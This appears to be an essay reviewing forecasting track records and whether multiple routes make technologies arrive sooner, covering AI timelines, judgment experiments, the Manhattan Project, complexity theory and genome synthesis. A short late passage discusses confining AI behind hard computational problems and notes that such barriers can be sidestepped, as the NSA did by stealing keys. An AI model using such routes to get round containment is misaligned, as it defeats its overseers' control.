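Scoring a complete list of forecasts avoids picking only the memorable ones. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) discusses a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 baffling. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

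Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, so Muehlhauser thought they had been hugely overconfident. He found support in a second list of innovations, which they called less likely. They gave those roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities up to about 83%, so they must have been even more confident in the first list. He also warned that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and that no survey from 1967 shows how obvious they seemed at the time.

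The result only partly supports Branwen. Albright counted "not yet" as a failure, so the 45% figure doesn't separate forecasts that were merely early from forecasts of things that may never happen. Some of the failures look like more than bad timing. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst-rated forecasts. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best.

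Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) bases the conclusion in its title on nonfiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which a collaborator marked as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky chose these writers because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not directly for their accuracy. But a reader called Chris-Lons suggested that writers whose imagined futures came to look ridiculous would have been less likely to join the Big Three, so the choice may still favor good forecasters.

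Other readers disputed the marks, and the predictions were worded so loosely that the score depends heavily on who is marking. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The collaborator marked this correct, then changed it to ambiguous after an objection from a reader called simon, who thought it was wrong. They also disagreed about Heinlein's promise that interplanetary travel was waiting "C.O.D.", or cash on delivery. The collaborator took this as a forecast of cheap commercial trips, while simon took it to mean that the technology would be ready if somebody paid for it.

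### Forecasts of AI

Recent AI forecasts are easier to score because many give numbers and dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done fairly well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Forecasters can therefore predict a technology too late as well as too early, and the AI enthusiasts were only months off, much closer than virtual reality's enthusiasts, who were off by decades.

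The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has publicly revised its dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave an even chance, were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

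The group's forecasts use two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading AI company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to keep all its human software engineers instead. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that the company would rather rely on entirely for research than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The first three rows below give medians, and the last gives the year in which each forecaster thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely. The early figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

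| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in November was larger than it looks, because the second milestone is harder. In August Kokotajlo had given that milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029. Then the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% in even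 the most aggressive version of their model.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) got similar dates from three kinds of evidence: the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and revenue. This had made the August forecast seem fairly robust, but all three were used to set the same quantity in a single model, so their agreement gave little protection against errors elsewhere in it. The ranges were more cautious than the medians. Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, a 43-year range about half as wide as the one in Michie's poll.

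Nobody can score the November forecast yet. It also assumes that no one deliberately slows AI down, which Lifland and colleagues want companies to do. If companies follow that advice, the forecast could miss its date without being wrong about the technology.

### What more routes do to a date

A technology can arrive sooner when there are many routes to it. If a single route has a 2% chance of succeeding in any year, it takes about 34 years to reach an even chance of success. With ten such independent routes, it takes about three and a half years.

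If all ten routes need a cheap component that will not exist for twenty years, the chance of success reaches 50% after about 23 and a half years. A hundred routes would reduce that to a little over twenty, but more routes could never bring it below twenty. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the routes share and when it will be ready, as well as how many routes there are. For virtual reality, the best evidence was the price of screens and sensors. For AI, a change in the speed of research can move the dates of many routes at once, which is why one report from METR could shift the AI Futures Project's forecast so far without anyone discovering a new route.

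## Do forecasters miss routes, and did the routes exist?

Branwen's advice to look for more routes assumes that people tend to overlook routes and that the routes they overlook often exist. Psychologists have tested the first assumption, and the history of the essay's examples offers some evidence on the second.

### Experiments on judgment

In the early 1970s the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag. To win the simple bet, they had to draw one red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. To win the conjunctive bet, they had to draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, returning each marble before the next draw, a 48% chance (0.9⁷). To win the disjunctive bet, they had to draw at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, again returning each one, a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷). Most people preferred the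 conjunctive bet to the simple one, and the simple one to the disjunctive one, so both times they chose the bet they were less likely to win.

In a 1974 passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *Mental Model*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman blamed anchoring. They argued that people start from the chance of success on a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little.

People undervalued the disjunctive bet, which supports Branwen, but they overvalued the conjunctive one, which suggests that a critic who examines a single design with many steps will tend to be too hopeful about it. Tversky and Kahneman used this second error to explain why projects overrun. They also pointed out that a nuclear reactor can fail if any essential part does, so people will underestimate that risk. The bets are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size, since the three chances were only two percentage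 points apart. Bar-Hillel also told people about every way to win, so they didn't have to think of any themselves.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice omissions from a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that 93 students saw a full tree with six named branches and one for "all other problems". Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated the share of starting failures that belonged to each branch shown. People who noticed the gaps should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

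| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the two student groups moved 16% and 28%. But only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree and 13 saw the full one, so the difference may be due to chance.

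In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. This is the closest match to Branwen's claim, because people gave an event a lower probability when they saw fewer ways for it to happen. But the event was a breakdown, so the same result implies that an inventor will overlook ways for a machine to fail. The missing branches were also familiar faults that do stop cars, whereas an overlooked route to a new technology may not exist.

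Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (1994) tested three explanations for the small increase in "other". These were availability (people don't think of causes that the tree leaves out), ambiguity in the branches, and the credibility of the story that came with the tree. Only availability is close to what Branwen alleges. Under the credibility explanation, someone who trusts whoever drew the tree may reasonably assume that it includes the main causes.

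Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that a branch seemed more important when they divided it into two (*Fault Trees*, reprinted 2012). An optimistic forecaster who lists three versions of the same battery as three routes may therefore become more confident without having learned anything.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a larger effect of this kind among political experts. Consultants often recommend imagining many detailed futures as a cure for overconfidence, so Tetlock had experts do this for the possible breakup of Canada and for Japan's economy. Econlib (2006) reported that their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but that the average total for the Canadian outcomes was 158% afterwards. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate.

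The effect was worst among specialists in the topic whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", people who draw on many ideas. Foxes were usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. Branwen calls the pessimists hedgehog-like, and Tetlock's result suggests that the recommended remedy can worsen the forecasts of the people most willing to use it.

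Tetlock could detect the error because only one of the outcomes could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to 100%. This check doesn't work for routes to a technology, because more than one may succeed. Three routes can each have a 50% chance of working, for a total of 150%. The forecaster can still estimate the chance that every route fails and ask whether it is believable. The Good Judgment Project later taught some of its forecasters both to imagine more futures and to keep the probabilities of exclusive outcomes from adding up to more than 100%.

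### Parallel work on the bomb and the Moon landing

Branwen says that the Manhattan and Apollo projects pursued several methods in parallel because only one had to succeed. This is broadly true of the Manhattan Project. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and the designers wanted to raise that to more than 80%. In late 1942 the project's leaders set aside gas centrifuges and went ahead with two other ways to separate the isotopes. Electromagnetic separation uses magnets, which bend the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The project also built reactors to make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb without any uranium separation.

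In 1944 the project added a third separation method, thermal diffusion, in which lighter molecules collect near a hot surface. None of the three plants was on course to produce enough bomb-grade uranium quickly by itself, so from March 1945 engineers ran them in series. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71% to 0.89%, gaseous diffusion to about 23%, and the electromagnetic plant to about 89%.

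The formula for a disjunctive goal fits this case poorly because it treats each route as either working or failing. Here, three methods that would each have been too slow alone were fast enough together. This supports optimism more than Branwen's version does, in which failed routes contribute nothing. Combining the methods also made the plants depend on one another, though not equally. Without thermal diffusion, the next plant would have started with about a fifth less uranium-235, and enrichment would have taken longer. Losing the electromagnetic plant would probably have delayed the uranium bomb well beyond August 1945, since no other plant could yet complete the enrichment.

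The plutonium bomb fits the essay better. Los Alamos first planned a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope that splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. The neutrons would have set off the chain reaction before the pieces came together, and the bomb would have fizzled. A critic who said the plutonium gun wouldn't work would have been right. That July the laboratory abandoned it and switched to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium much faster. A small group had worked on implosion since 1943, when few colleagues thought it promising. The first implosion device worked in July 1945.

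Apollo is a poorer example. NASA considered sending one enormous rocket directly to the Moon, assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit, or leaving the main craft in lunar orbit while a small lander went down. It compared these plans on paper, chose the lunar-orbit plan in July 1962, and did not build the others as insurance. That plan was strongly conjunctive, since the astronauts could get home only if the lander's single ascent engine fired and the two craft met again in orbit. There was some parallel work on components, such as the lander's descent engine, for which two companies developed competing designs until NASA picked one in 1965.

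Both projects are famous because they succeeded. The American program to build a nuclear-powered airplane also paid for parallel work, with General Electric and Pratt & Whitney developing different ways to carry heat from a reactor to the engines. Either design needed heavy shielding to protect the crew from radiation, so having a second one did little to address the main difficulty. President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, after it had run for fifteen years and cost about $1 billion.

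### What a hard problem rules out

Branwen's complaint about arguments from computational complexity relies on the terms NP, P and NP-hard. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in P if a computer can also find a solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP and prove that P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

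In 3-SAT, a standard example, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains at most three conditions, at least one of which must hold. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve every case exactly in polynomial time. NP-hardness alone doesn't determine how long a typical case takes or how good an approximate answer might be.

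The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of hardness to argue against a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Branwen recounts the argument in another essay, *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam observed that computational chemistry was still difficult even though computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s. He added that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult, and that designing a better mind might be too. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

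The 70% seems to come from assuming that doubling a designer's ability multiplies the intelligence of the mind it can build by only √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. But in Naam's example, a human team with an intelligence of 1 has already built an AI with an intelligence of 2. By the same scaling, that AI should be able to build one with an intelligence of about 2.8. Branwen objects more simply that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor. Neither objection refutes Naam's broader point that each gain might be harder to achieve than the last.

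Branwen's general reply is a list of ways round a hardness result, in roughly increasing order of practical importance:

1. Find a fundamentally better algorithm, if the supposed barrier rests on a mistaken proof, an unproved conjecture or an assumption about the kind of computer.
2. Use a randomized algorithm that is occasionally wrong, and run it several times.
3. Aim for good performance on typical cases instead of the worst ones.
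4. Write an algorithm for one kind of input instead of all of them.
5. Accept an approximate answer.
6. Change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots need not see as well as people do.
7. Solve other problems, which people cannot or will not attempt.

Several of these have worked on a large scale. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. One planning program solved a satisfiability problem with about 1.5 million variables and 142 million clauses.

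Protein folding followed a similar course. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. The proofs that folding is hard concern finding the lowest-energy shape of any possible chain in a simplified model. AlphaFold learned from known structures and comparisons of related proteins, and it makes approximate predictions for the kinds of proteins that evolution has produced. Natural proteins often fold in seconds or less, which already suggested that they are not the worst cases. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that have no fixed shape, and it reveals little about the steps by which a chain folds. Its success shows that one of Naam's examples was easier in practice than in theory, but leaves open how hard it is to design a better mind.

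An event in October 2026 tested the first item on the list. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than 1. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, but Beame (2024) considered it reasonable in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity*. As of August 2026, the best known algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every combination, but doubling n still squares the number of steps.

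OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, and so did Anthropic's. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, with a proof formalized in Lean so that a computer can check every step. A running time of 2^o(n) has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. It can still outgrow every polynomial, as 2^√n does, so P versus NP remains open. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that many hardness results for other problems had assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, and have now lost that support.

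The result had no practical effect, at least at first. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. This fits Branwen's ranking, which puts better complexity classes last in practical importance, and shows that removing a supposed barrier does not by itself provide a usable route. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so more practical algorithms may follow.

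Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, defended arguments from hardness before the refutation, in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", while hardness has an exact definition and applies to every possible solver, however clever. Cryptographers already protect messages by forcing an attacker to solve a hard problem, and Adams suggests that engineers could confine AI in the same way. Even without deliberate barriers, he expects AI to run into hard problems as often as people do.

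Adams relies on P ≠ NP, so the refutation doesn't affect the formal part of this argument. Much of Branwen's list also fails for cryptography, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases and an approximately correct key is useless. But Branwen points out that the American National Security Agency often got around encryption without breaking the mathematics, for instance by stealing keys or by intercepting computers in the mail to implant bugs. A hard problem can block an AI only if the AI can't reach its goal without solving it. Adams's claim that natural obstacles will block an AI in this way is much less certain than the theorems behind it.

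### Two ways to design a genome

Branwen bets that genome synthesis will arrive before iterated embryo selection, one of the few places where the essay predicts a winner by counting routes. Both technologies would produce human genomes optimized for chosen traits. In each round of embryo selection, technicians would choose the embryos with the best DNA and breed the next batch from their stem cells. A round might take months rather than the decades of a human generation. Genome synthesis would skip the breeding, because chemists would make short pieces of DNA to a design, join them into whole chromosomes and put these into a cell.

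Branwen acknowledged that embryo selection had a considerable head start, but it had only one way of converting cells, whereas synthesis had many ways of making DNA. The cost of synthesis was also falling exponentially, and further methods, such as specialized yeast, might lower it more. The essay doesn't give a date or a probability for the bet.

Genome synthesis has progressed. In January 2025 an international consortium announced the last of yeast's 16 synthetic chromosomes, completing a set of designs for a genome of about 12 million DNA letters. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion, or 250 times as many. In June 2025 the Wellcome Trust gave £10 million to the Synthetic Human Genome Project, which aims to develop the necessary tools and make a single human chromosome. As of late 2026, the project is in the second of its five years. Branwen expected the cost of a human genome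 to fall to a few million dollars. At seven cents a letter, a typical low price for synthetic genes in recent years, the DNA alone would cost about $210 million before assembly, so the price would have to fall seventyfold to reach $3 million.

The cell conversions that embryo selection needs have advanced too. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan had already made mouse eggs from stem cells and bred healthy pups from them. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs using skin cells. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then induced the egg to discard half its chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilized eggs developed for around six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

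Those eggs are far from good enough for repeated breeding. Their chromosomes also did not exchange segments as they do when eggs form naturally, which would limit the new combinations available for selection. Still, the experiment weakens Branwen's case that there is probably only one effective procedure, because it made eggs from body cells without taking stem cells through the normal stages of development.

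Synthesis has fewer routes than Branwen's count suggests. Branwen counts ways of making DNA, but producing a child with a designed genome also requires getting that DNA to work inside an embryo. Technicians could transfer the nucleus of a cell with synthetic chromosomes into an egg, as in cloning, or turn such cells into eggs and sperm. The second option needs the same conversions that Branwen considers the weak point of embryo selection. If those prove impossible, synthesis would have to rely on something like cloning, however many ways chemists find to make DNA. Neither technology is ready, so the bet is still unsettled.
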